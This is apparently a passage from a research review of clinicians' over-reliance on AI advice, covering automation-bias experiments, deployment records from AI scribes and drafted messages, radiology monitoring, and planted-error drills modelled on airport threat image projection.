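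**Attitudes to AI** were a poor guide to behaviour. In the first of the two drug experiments, neither a physician's general attitude to AI nor her rating of this system's reliability predicted how she treated patients. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment rated advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but relied on it just as much. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have failed to pick out the people who followed wrong advice. (The AI label can matter in other conditions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reused the same materials with only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI.)

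Experience is the personal characteristic with the most support as a predictor of susceptibility to wrong advice, although the evidence conflicts. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on how often the bias occurs and what causes it, with a focus on health care. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, the review includes evidence that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but also evidence that familiarity with a tool can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept wrong information. Experience clearly helped in the mammography and aneurysm studies, but none of the personal factors that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted susceptibility.

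Experience is also specific to a task. A radiologist who has read mammograms for 20 years may be close to a beginner at reading scans of brain arteries. A hospital already knows which of its doctors are junior, so it can give them more support without monitoring anyone's clicks.

### What the situation contributes

The effect of wrong advice depends heavily on the case. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians stayed fairly accurate on one case even when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy dropped sharply on two others, where the abnormality was in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

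How a hospital presents and stores the AI's output also matters. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, found that wrong results misled radiologists less when the system drew a box around the suspicious region. The box probably helps radiologists check a finding faster because it shows them where to look.

Wrong results also misled the radiologists less when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's findings instead of keeping them in the patient's file. This is a problem for monitoring, which requires a record of what the AI recommended. A radiologist may hesitate to contradict a finding if someone could later use it against her. But the study was a pilot, and an internal log that no patient or lawyer sees might not have the same effect.

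Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, explain automation bias mainly by the effort of checking a system's output. Earlier researchers had mostly thought that the bias arises when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera's review also found it in single tasks, typically in diagnosis and where the output was laborious to verify. They suggest that reducing mental load could reduce the bias. The studies they reviewed are uneven, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

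The two reviewers also helped test part of this idea in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. In that experiment, 120 medical students in their final two years prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Three cases came with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. In each case with incorrect alerts, the system failed to warn of a real prescribing error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug. Students missed the real error in 49% of cases without alerts and 78% of cases with incorrect ones. They left out a safe drug in 7% of cases without alerts, compared with 64% when a false alarm warned against it.

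The researchers then made some cases more demanding, with 17 pieces of information instead of six, and interrupted the students during others. Neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. This counts against the view that clinicians accept wrong advice simply because they are busy. It is weaker evidence that the effort of checking doesn't matter, because every alert linked directly to a drug reference, which made checking fairly easy throughout. The researchers had also warned the students that the alerts had occasionally been wrong and instructed them to always consult the reference.

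Case difficulty and presentation both have some direct support as causes of overtrust, but the role of workload is uncertain, and none of these experiments has shown that overtrust is a stable trait. To test that, researchers would need to give the same clinicians wrong advice on separate occasions, preferably from different AI systems, and see whether the same people followed it each time. Gaube and colleagues and Vinas and colleagues tested each physician only once. A flag may still identify a clinician who will miss more errors next month, but if that is because she will still be reading the hardest scans, the remedy would be to change how the hospital assigns and supports that work.

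### Differences from clinical practice

All of these experiments gave clinicians wrong advice far more often than a useful clinical system should, and half of those listed here did not compare performance with and without AI advice.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Compared with work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms after the first 10 | No |
| *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* | 27% of suggestions | Yes |
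| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | About half of 20 scans | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | No |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | 3 of the 6 cases with alerts | Yes |
| Vinas and colleagues | Meaningless labels for all 60 patients | No |

Researchers need this many errors to have enough to count, but the error rate strongly affects the total harm. The inexperienced radiologists in the benchmark study would grade about 62% of mammograms correctly if the AI's suggestions were wrong on 30% of them, but about 78% if the suggestions were wrong on only 2% and the radiologists were just as easily misled.

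Clinicians at work may be more or less easily misled than participants in these experiments. Frequent errors could make participants suspicious, and clinicians who almost never see an error may check less, in which case the experiments understate the problem. On the other hand, doctors may take more care at work because carelessness there can harm a patient, which it can't in an online case. They can also read the patient's history, order another test or ask a colleague, none of which Vinas and colleagues allowed. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger.

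The tools were often simulated too. Neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Gaube and colleagues used the output of a working system when they tested how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Real errors may be easier to spot than invented ones if they are absurd, or harder if they occur on the same images that confuse people. The cases of mistaken atrial fibrillation cited in *Black Box Warning* show that clinicians do accept wrong computer output about real patients. But a short experiment cannot measure how often that happens with a given system, or detect slower changes such as the loss of skill that researchers suspect among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

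## Records from AI systems in clinical use

Unlike the experiments, records from AI systems in clinical use cover real patients and errors at the rate they normally occur, but few hospitals check whether the outputs that clinicians accepted were correct.

### Drafted messages

The family doctor who sent 400 drafts unchanged would stand out at most places that have published figures. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at Stanford Health Care used only 132 (about 8%) of a sample of 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The sample covered 11 specialties from October 2024 to January 2025. A language model checked every draft and found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used and 0.69 among the rest.

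That is what one would expect if clinicians read the drafts and picked the better ones. The evidence is weak, though, because the language model was unreliable at finding errors. A physician who checked 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, while the model found errors in 36. Their lists of errors matched exactly for only half of the drafts. Even by the model's count, the 132 used drafts contained about 36 errors, and nobody reported how many of those errors clinicians corrected before sending.

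Use can be much higher elsewhere. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, an observational study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases. When physicians kept more than a tenth of a draft, they typically kept about 86% of it. They wrote these replies faster but read for longer before acting, so their total time in the inbox hardly changed. They may have been checking the draft during the extra reading time, or they may only have had more text to read.

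*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and concludes that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. These figures are for groups, so a few clinicians could still be sending every draft unread.

### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation during a visit and drafts the clinical note. Physicians seem to keep most of what it writes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis Health in California, who used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 individual notes. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

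Physicians varied very widely in how much they edited. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. A deployer looking for overtrust would probably start with the physician who changed the least, but part of the variation comes from the type of work. The median share of words changed was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), although only 21 notes came from otolaryngology. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites earlier research in which editing also varied by note section and by clinician.

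The UC Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They had no concerns about 68%, but 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the physician's plan.

Nobody matched these ratings to the unedited notes. If the 143 unedited notes had serious errors at the same 5.3% rate, about eight went into patients' records uncorrected. The true number is probably lower, because a physician who notices a serious error will usually fix it. But each physician rated drafts of her own visits, so one who reads carelessly would report few errors and also make few edits. Most physicians also rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to, despite repeated reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds. A hospital can't rely on its clinicians to report which accepted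 notes were wrong.

Other evaluations have found more errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. Even at that rate, 30% of drafts would need no correction, which is twice the share that the UC Davis physicians left unedited. Their overall figure therefore doesn't suggest careless acceptance, but it doesn't rule it out, because changes of wording also count as edits. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, little research has compared real drafts with the final notes to see what clinicians changed.

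Editing data also leave out the drafts that clinicians abandon. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* describes a network of emergency departments where 166 of 329 clinicians used an AI scribe, for less than 9% of all notes. They started 17,780 recordings, and 13,400 led to a signed AI note. The other quarter could include drafts that clinicians rejected and recordings that failed for technical reasons. A clinician who discards every bad draft and signs the good ones unedited would have a perfect acceptance rate because she is careful.

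### Agreement in imaging

The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, participating sites submit both, and a language model reads each report to answer a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the reports agree with the AI. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 uses the registry covers, including blood clots in the lung and neck fractures, but gives no agreement rates for them.

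The registry uses the radiologist's report in place of a verified correct answer. This is a practical way to monitor the AI, which is the registry's purpose, but it hides overtrust. If a radiologist copies the AI's mistake into her report, the registry records agreement and the AI looks more accurate than it is.

The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes results for each facility rather than each radiologist. If disagreements between radiologists and the AI increase, a site can trace the cases to particular patients and physicians, using identifiers that stay behind its firewall. This procedure finds only cases where the radiologist overrode the AI, so it misses wrong results that the radiologist accepted.

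Some researchers have also checked whether the clinician or the AI was right when they disagreed. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a single-centre study by Savage and colleagues of 9,954 head scans from 2021. The radiologists worked without AI in the first phase and received its alerts about possible brain bleeds in the second. A panel of radiologists assessed the disagreements. Accuracy was around 99% and did not differ significantly between the phases.

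The radiologists raised slightly more false alarms with the AI. They correctly cleared 99.8% of scans without a bleed when working alone and 99.3% with AI support, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the AI caused the difference, it led to about five extra false alarms per 1,000 clear scans. That is much smaller than the drops in accuracy in the mammography experiment, where errors were far more common and the task was harder. However, the two phases involved different patients, and a panel that settles disagreements won't find a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

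Radiologists who use such tools generally say they don't defer to them. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that marks possible brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and four said they looked less thoroughly at scans it had labelled negative. Many were annoyed by the tool, and only 12 found its false alarms acceptably rare. These are self-reports and may not match how radiologists behave. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists who rated AI advice as worse relied on it just as much.

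Published review times are rare. In Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, says he could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds before his hospital introduced AI drafts and now takes about 45. The 30 seconds he saves may all be time he used to spend dictating. The hospital would need to record how long he looks at the images to know whether he also checks them less.

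### Advice that clinicians mostly reject

The usual complaint about drug-safety alerts is that clinicians ignore them. These alerts warn prescribers about allergies, interactions and doses, and most come from fixed rules rather than machine learning. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

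A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are thinking independently. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, including 92% of those for allergy warnings but only 12% of those for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. A rule that flags only low override rates would miss a prescriber who dismisses every alert by reflex, even though she is checking as little as one who accepts every alert.

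Physicians also reverse the advice of newer tools. In *Healthcare AI’s next challenge isn’t adoption. It’s reliability*, Bari recalls a meeting at which a health system was deciding whether to renew its contract for a decision-support tool. The override log showed that physicians had reversed more than 40% of the tool's recommendations over six months, and nobody had raised it. Bari, an executive at the AI data company iMerit, names neither the health system nor the tool, so the story is hard to verify. The log also didn't show whether the tool was poor or the physicians were dismissing good advice, both of which happen. As an example of a poor tool, Bari mentions a widely used sepsis model that, in an outside test, caught only 33% of cases and predicted sepsis barely better than chance.

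Even an expert reviewer may be unable to say whether the clinician or the AI was right about a treatment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* tested a sepsis treatment model with 24 intensive care clinicians, using real patients' records but outside routine care. Some clinicians always ignored the advice, while others always followed at least part of it. The rest decided case by case, either taking the whole recommendation or adjusting parts of it. The researchers could not score these choices as right or wrong, because experts disagree about how to treat sepsis and patients may do badly even after the best decision. A hospital that flagged clinicians who always followed the model would have the same problem judging their decisions.

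Clinicians can also stop asking AI for advice. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a four-week pilot in an emergency department, where doctors could open a tool for suggestions about their patients. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Use still fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

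The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later.

The emergency doctors in the pilot opened the software less often when they were tired, which doesn't fit the common worry that tired clinicians rely more on AI. One possible explanation is that tired people do whatever takes the least effort. The emergency doctors had to open the software to get advice, so going without it was easier, but a doctor with a finished draft already on her screen saves effort by sending it. The pilot didn't test situations where the output is already on the screen. Opening a tool less often also doesn't show how carefully the doctors read its output when they did open it.

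### Insurance doctors who signed denials in batches

Physicians who review claims for insurers don't treat the patients. The best-known records of their decisions come from PxDx, a system at the US insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). PxDx checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch.

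According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not review the claims individually.

PxDx was a rule-based algorithm that matched codes and did not learn from data. Cigna has said that it involves no AI, only simple sorting technology that the company has used for more than a decade. It also says that it pays the vast majority of claims in the system automatically, and that the review happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care. (A patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill.)

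The speed of the reviews does not prove that the denials were wrong, since a fixed rule can apply a patient's policy correctly. Overtrust is also a doubtful explanation. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once may have no opinion about the algorithm's accuracy and be doing the job as her employer designed it. Reminding her to review each claim independently would be pointless unless her employer also gave her time to do it.

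### Colonoscopies after the AI was switched off

An acceptance log cannot show whether clinicians are getting worse at working without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

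If the drop is real and the AI caused it, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. But the study was observational, and doctors did not choose at random which patients to examine without AI. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but could not adjust for everything that might have influenced the choice.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload as another explanation. Counting examinations with AI, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The detection rate with AI supports his doubts. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved on their own before the AI arrived. Lost skill alone would not easily explain this, because the AI should have made up for at least some of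 it. Every doctor had also performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose such a well-practiced skill.

The result justifies repeating the study with random assignment, but it does not establish that AI erodes skill. The drop occurred in examinations where the AI was off, so a hospital that monitored only how doctors responded to the AI's marks would have missed it.

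### Who monitors individual clinicians

No one appears to have published an evaluation of a programme that flags individual clinicians for overtrust in AI, and no hospital has published how it responds to such a flag. The chief executive of Pieces Technologies says the company reviews acceptance rates with clients, but the company has not described any consequences for clinicians.

Among the hospitals, UC Davis Health comes closest to monitoring clinicians for overtrust. Its scribe vendor supplied a figure for how much each physician edited notes on average. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign of changes in vigilance. They also want to compare the vendor's figures with physicians' own ratings of errors. They don't propose a threshold for individual physicians, or reminders or retraining for those who edit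 little.

Many hospitals don't yet monitor the AI itself. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not doing so, often because their projects were still at an early stage. Those who had evaluated a system commonly compared its results with radiology reports by hand. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 deployment studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some of those hospitals may have had one that the studies didn't mention.

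Some health system leaders doubt that clinicians can stay vigilant when using AI. At a conference in April 2026, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms", and Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that physicians would not check every summary and citation. *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that both then discussed planning the whole workflow around a tool, but does not report either of them suggesting that individual doctors be tracked.

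The clearest documented case of an organisation monitoring individual reviewers concerns productivity rather than overtrust. In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna tracked the productivity of its physician reviewers and threatened to fire one of them, Debby Day, who said she worked slowly because she was checking cases properly. The cases came to her from nurses rather than an AI. Cigna replied that it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. Cigna could have used these records to identify doctors who approved recommendations too quickly to have read them, but by Day's account, managers used them to pressure her to work faster.

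## Tests that plant errors in AI output

A deployer seldom knows which of the AI outputs its clinicians accepted were wrong, but it can test clinicians by inserting wrong outputs itself. Hunter and colleagues call this kind of test a reliance drill. An organisation secretly makes the AI's advice worse than what the person would have produced alone, and the person passes by rejecting it.

Hunter and colleagues describe five steps and apply them to a doctor's AI-drafted emails. The deployer first chooses an error that matters but is not so obvious that anyone would notice it. The error must also make the draft worse than the reply the doctor would have written alone. Doctors generally give patients reliable information, so any mistake that could harm a patient's health qualifies here. The choice is harder when speed matters, because a quick draft with a small mistake can be more useful than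 a perfect reply that arrives late. If it is unclear in advance how bad an error has to be, the deployer can plant errors of varying severity. Missing a glaring error is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one. Staff can write the errors by hand, but having the language model introduce them is less work.

The deployer then assesses the risk, which is fairly low for email because most messages are not urgent and the software can block all sending during a drill. A doctor with an urgent message could suspend the drills.

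In the drill, about one draft in a thousand contains a small amount of wrong medical information, and the system flags any doctor who tries to send it. Investigators then check that the error did no harm and explain the test to the doctor. The last step is to correct over-reliance, starting by telling the doctor what she missed.

One altered draft in a thousand is a very low rate for judging one person. The family doctor who sends 400 drafts in a winter has a 33% chance of receiving at least one altered draft. She would need about 3,000 drafts, or more than seven such winters, to receive three on average.

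### Why planted errors are stronger evidence than acceptances

Accepting a planted error is always a mistake, so even a few such acceptances are informative. Take again the vigilant clinician who catches 70% of errors. Her chance of missing three planted errors in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A clinician who never checks will miss all three. If 10% of clinicians never check, the probability that someone who misses all three is one of them is

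0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027) ≈ 80%

The equivalent figure for a perfect acceptance record over 100 cases was 31%, and it fell to 14% when the AI was more accurate. The planted-error figure does not depend on the AI's error rate, so these tests are most useful with accurate systems, where acceptance records provide the least evidence.

The number of planted errors matters a great deal. In the hospital group with 500 clinicians, of whom 50 never check, the results would be:

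| Rule for flagging | Non-checkers flagged | Vigilant clinicians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed one out of one | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| Missed two out of two | 50 | about 40 | 55% |
| Missed three out of three | 50 | about 12 | 80% |

A single missed error is therefore slightly weaker evidence than the perfect record over 100 cases. The email example flags a doctor after one miss, which is defensible only because the first response is mild.

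The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Suppose all three planted errors involve the same drug interaction, which a careful doctor does not know. If she misses one, she will miss the others too, so three misses are no better evidence than one, and the figure falls back to 27%. A deployer can reduce this problem by varying the errors.

It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are harder, and the vigilant clinician catches only 40% of them, she misses all three 22% of the time and only 34% of the flags are correct. If they are easier, the rule flags fewer vigilant clinicians, but passing no longer shows that a clinician would catch the system's real errors. The rule also fails to flag most clinicians who catch only 30% of errors, because they miss all three just 34% of the time.

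### Planted threats in airport baggage screening

The closest existing practice is threat image projection, which airports have used for at least two decades. The system projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. If the security screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without the projected image. The system records every hit and miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and those who fall short often have to recertify before they can screen again.

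Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. The analysis measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If the test was hard enough, about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as mandatory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 planted threats per screener.

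The number of planted threats needed for a reliable score grew as scores improved. By the last six months, most screeners detected so many of the threats that their scores hardly differed, and a reliability of 0.8 required 324 threats per screener. About 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling results over a large sample.

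Three planted errors can help find a clinician who never checks, if everyone else checks fairly well, but ranking clinicians who all check with varying skill is harder and takes hundreds. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a clinician would need to review about 7,400 AI outputs to receive 214 planted errors. At a rate of one in a thousand, she would need to review 214,000. Clinicians may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, in which case fewer planted errors would be enough.

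Airport screeners' scores on planted threats predicted how well they detected real objects. In almost 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security, and screeners detected 79% of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of detecting the item. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

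However, planted threats were easier to detect than the real items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 83 screeners a simulated task with images from an airport's system. About one image in six looked artificial, often because the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The artificial look raised the detection rate by only about 1 percentage point. Bags with little in them, where a threat is easy to see, had a larger effect. Excluding them lowered the detection rate by about 10 points. A hospital that plants errors in easy cases would similarly overestimate how well its clinicians catch errors.

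It is less clear that planted threats make screeners better at finding real ones. There is good reason to expect this, since people miss targets more often when they are rare, and planted threats make targets more common. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or become familiar with the images.

Threat image projection is also limited as a comparison with health care because no adviser tells the screener that the bag is safe. A miss shows that she failed to find the threat, but it is not evidence that she deferred to a machine.

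### Planted cases in breast screening

The closest clinical precedent also tested searching rather than trust in AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. They gave the images fictitious names and records, and blocked the results from official reporting. They told any radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report that the case was a test.

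The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed during normal work. The images carried marks from older computer-aided detection software, but the study did not test how the radiologists responded to the marks.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use the method to audit individuals or groups. Their study could not have judged individuals, because each radiologist saw only about eight planted cases. Auditing a group requires far fewer planted cases per person. If 500 clinicians each received three planted errors, a deployer could estimate the group's detection rate to within about 2 percentage points, assuming misses are independent.

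No hospital appears to have published results from planting wrong AI advice in live clinical work, but two data protection regulators have suggested tests of this kind for automated decisions in general. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond. It limits them to situations where they would not harm staff performance or affect individuals. *Human review*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option, but gives little detail.

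Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why organisations may prefer a checklist to a test. A checklist can confirm that staff attended a course on automation bias, but not that they catch wrong outputs. A test can show this, but it needs people who know how to run experiments, and the result may not apply to another department. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test as software and staff change.

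### Objections to testing clinicians this way

A planted error could hurt a patient, so Hunter and colleagues argue that the design of a drill should depend on how confident investigators are that they can stop it in time. Managers can secretly schedule drills away from emergencies, and some doctors can be allowed to suspend them. Where decisions are rushed or irreversible, or there are few fail-safes, investigators may need a separate test environment.

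This reply is convincing for email, where harm requires a click that software can block. It is less convincing for a sepsis score, because a nurse who sees a falsely low score may not go to the patient's bedside, which software cannot block.

Drills also involve deceiving staff, but only the timing has to be a surprise. Airport screeners know that the system tests them. The radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent, and none reported recognising a planted case during normal work. A hospital could likewise tell clinicians that it runs drills, and ask for their agreement, without revealing which outputs it has altered. This removes much of the ethical objection and does little to weaken the measurement.

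The clinician still has to work with a tool whose output her employer sometimes makes wrong on purpose, and she may start to treat real faults as tests. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no image was projected. Buser and colleagues propose frequent covert tests with real objects.

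Staff may also become anxious if they feel their employer could trick them at any moment. Hunter and colleagues recommend monitoring morale and mental health, and explaining the purpose of each drill afterwards. Monitoring can detect distress but will not prevent it. How the deployer uses the results probably matters more. The EDPS advises that failures should lead to reviews of the whole system, "not scapegoating". Some clinicians might avoid drills by switching to unmonitored AI tools, which would leave patients less protected. The proposed remedy is to explain in the debriefing that outside tools may be unreliable or insecure.

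Planted errors may also make clinicians too sceptical. Laboratory evidence for this risk comes from *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), which tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader of a mammogram. Volunteers who were not radiologists looked for faint discs that imitated tumours. Planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the planted images and received feedback on them. Compared with double reading, they found more of the genuine targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not convincingly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe therefore could not recommend a clinical trial.

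A drill that alters one draft in a thousand should cause a much smaller shift than planting targets in almost half of all images, but raising the rate to get enough data on each clinician would make the shift more likely. Hunter and colleagues would use debriefings to tell doctors that AI can also catch things they would overlook, and that they should neither dismiss it nor trust it blindly.

Because these drills score only the response to planted errors, a clinician who rejects every AI recommendation passes them all, and a debriefing can't fix that. In the ear study, clinicians who rejected the system's advice were usually wrong, so a test that rewards rejecting everything could harm patients. A better drill would also score how clinicians respond to correct output. The mammogram study did something similar by including 50 normal cases. Radiologists wrongly reported 20% of them as abnormal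 during routine work.

### Live drills and simulation

A deployer can also plant errors in the records of invented patients, as the mammogram researchers did, or run the whole test as a simulation.

| Where the error appears | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI output for a real patient | Clinicians behave as they normally do | A missed error can affect the patient's care |
| AI output for an invented patient in the normal queue | No real patient depends on the answer | Staff must create a convincing record and keep it out of official files |
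| Simulated session | Clinicians can face many errors in an hour without risk to patients | Clinicians know that it is a test |

Simulation probably makes clinicians look more vigilant than they are. The radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than at work, though cancers were also far more common in the laboratory (50% of cases, compared with about 1%). A simulation that packs many errors into an hour is also an artificial setting where errors are unusually common. A clinician who misses obvious errors in such a simulation is likely to miss them at work too, but one who catches them may still be careless on a normal day.

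An invented patient is the best compromise when a radiologist reads scans without meeting the patient, but it would not work for a family doctor who knows her patients or a nurse whose patient is in the next room.

### The trial that nobody has reported

Hunter and colleagues propose a randomised trial but report no results from any drill. In the trial, at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another would receive AI advice, and a third would receive the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with planted errors, followed by feedback. An optional fourth group would get the planted errors without feedback.

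The trial would compare how often AI advice led students to miss questions that the unaided group usually got right. It would also compare total scores, because a drill that reduced over-reliance but lowered those scores would have made the students too sceptical of the AI.

No such trial appears to have been published since. Even a positive result would not show whether the effect lasts beyond an hour, or whether it holds for experienced clinicians treating patients as well as for students answering exam questions.

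## Trials of reminders, feedback, retraining and workflow changes

No published trial appears to have tested the full sequence, in which a deployer flags clinicians for overtrust and then reminds or retrains them. Researchers have tested parts of it, usually on everyone in a group instead of only on people with a suspicious record. Much of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other behaviour, such as prescribing antibiotics or clicking links in fraudulent emails.

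A hospital cannot fill this gap by checking whether its flagged clinicians improve. In the earlier example of a hospital group with 500 clinicians, a rule that flags everyone who accepts every recommendation over 100 cases picks out about 110 vigilant clinicians and 50 who never check. Even without a reminder, each vigilant clinician has a 76% chance of overriding at least one recommendation in her next 100 cases. About 84 of the 160 flagged clinicians would therefore lose their perfect records anyway, and the hospital could report a success rate above 50% for a reminder that had no effect. A fair test needs a comparison group of flagged clinicians, chosen at random, who receive no reminder.

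### Warnings about AI error

The simplest reminder is a warning, given just before people use an AI, that AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such messages in three experiments with 616 people, none recruited as clinicians. The participants imagined that they were doctors and sorted 60 pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled every sample and got 10 wrong, all of which had the same 60–40 mix of colours. The participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

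| Experiment | Message to the warned group | Errors on the misleading samples, warned | Errors on the misleading samples, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of this AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2 (198 online volunteers) | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 online volunteers) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning roughly halves errors. In the third, which repeated the second with new participants, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who sorted the same samples without AI were wrong 4% of the time, and the warned group still made about eight times as many errors.

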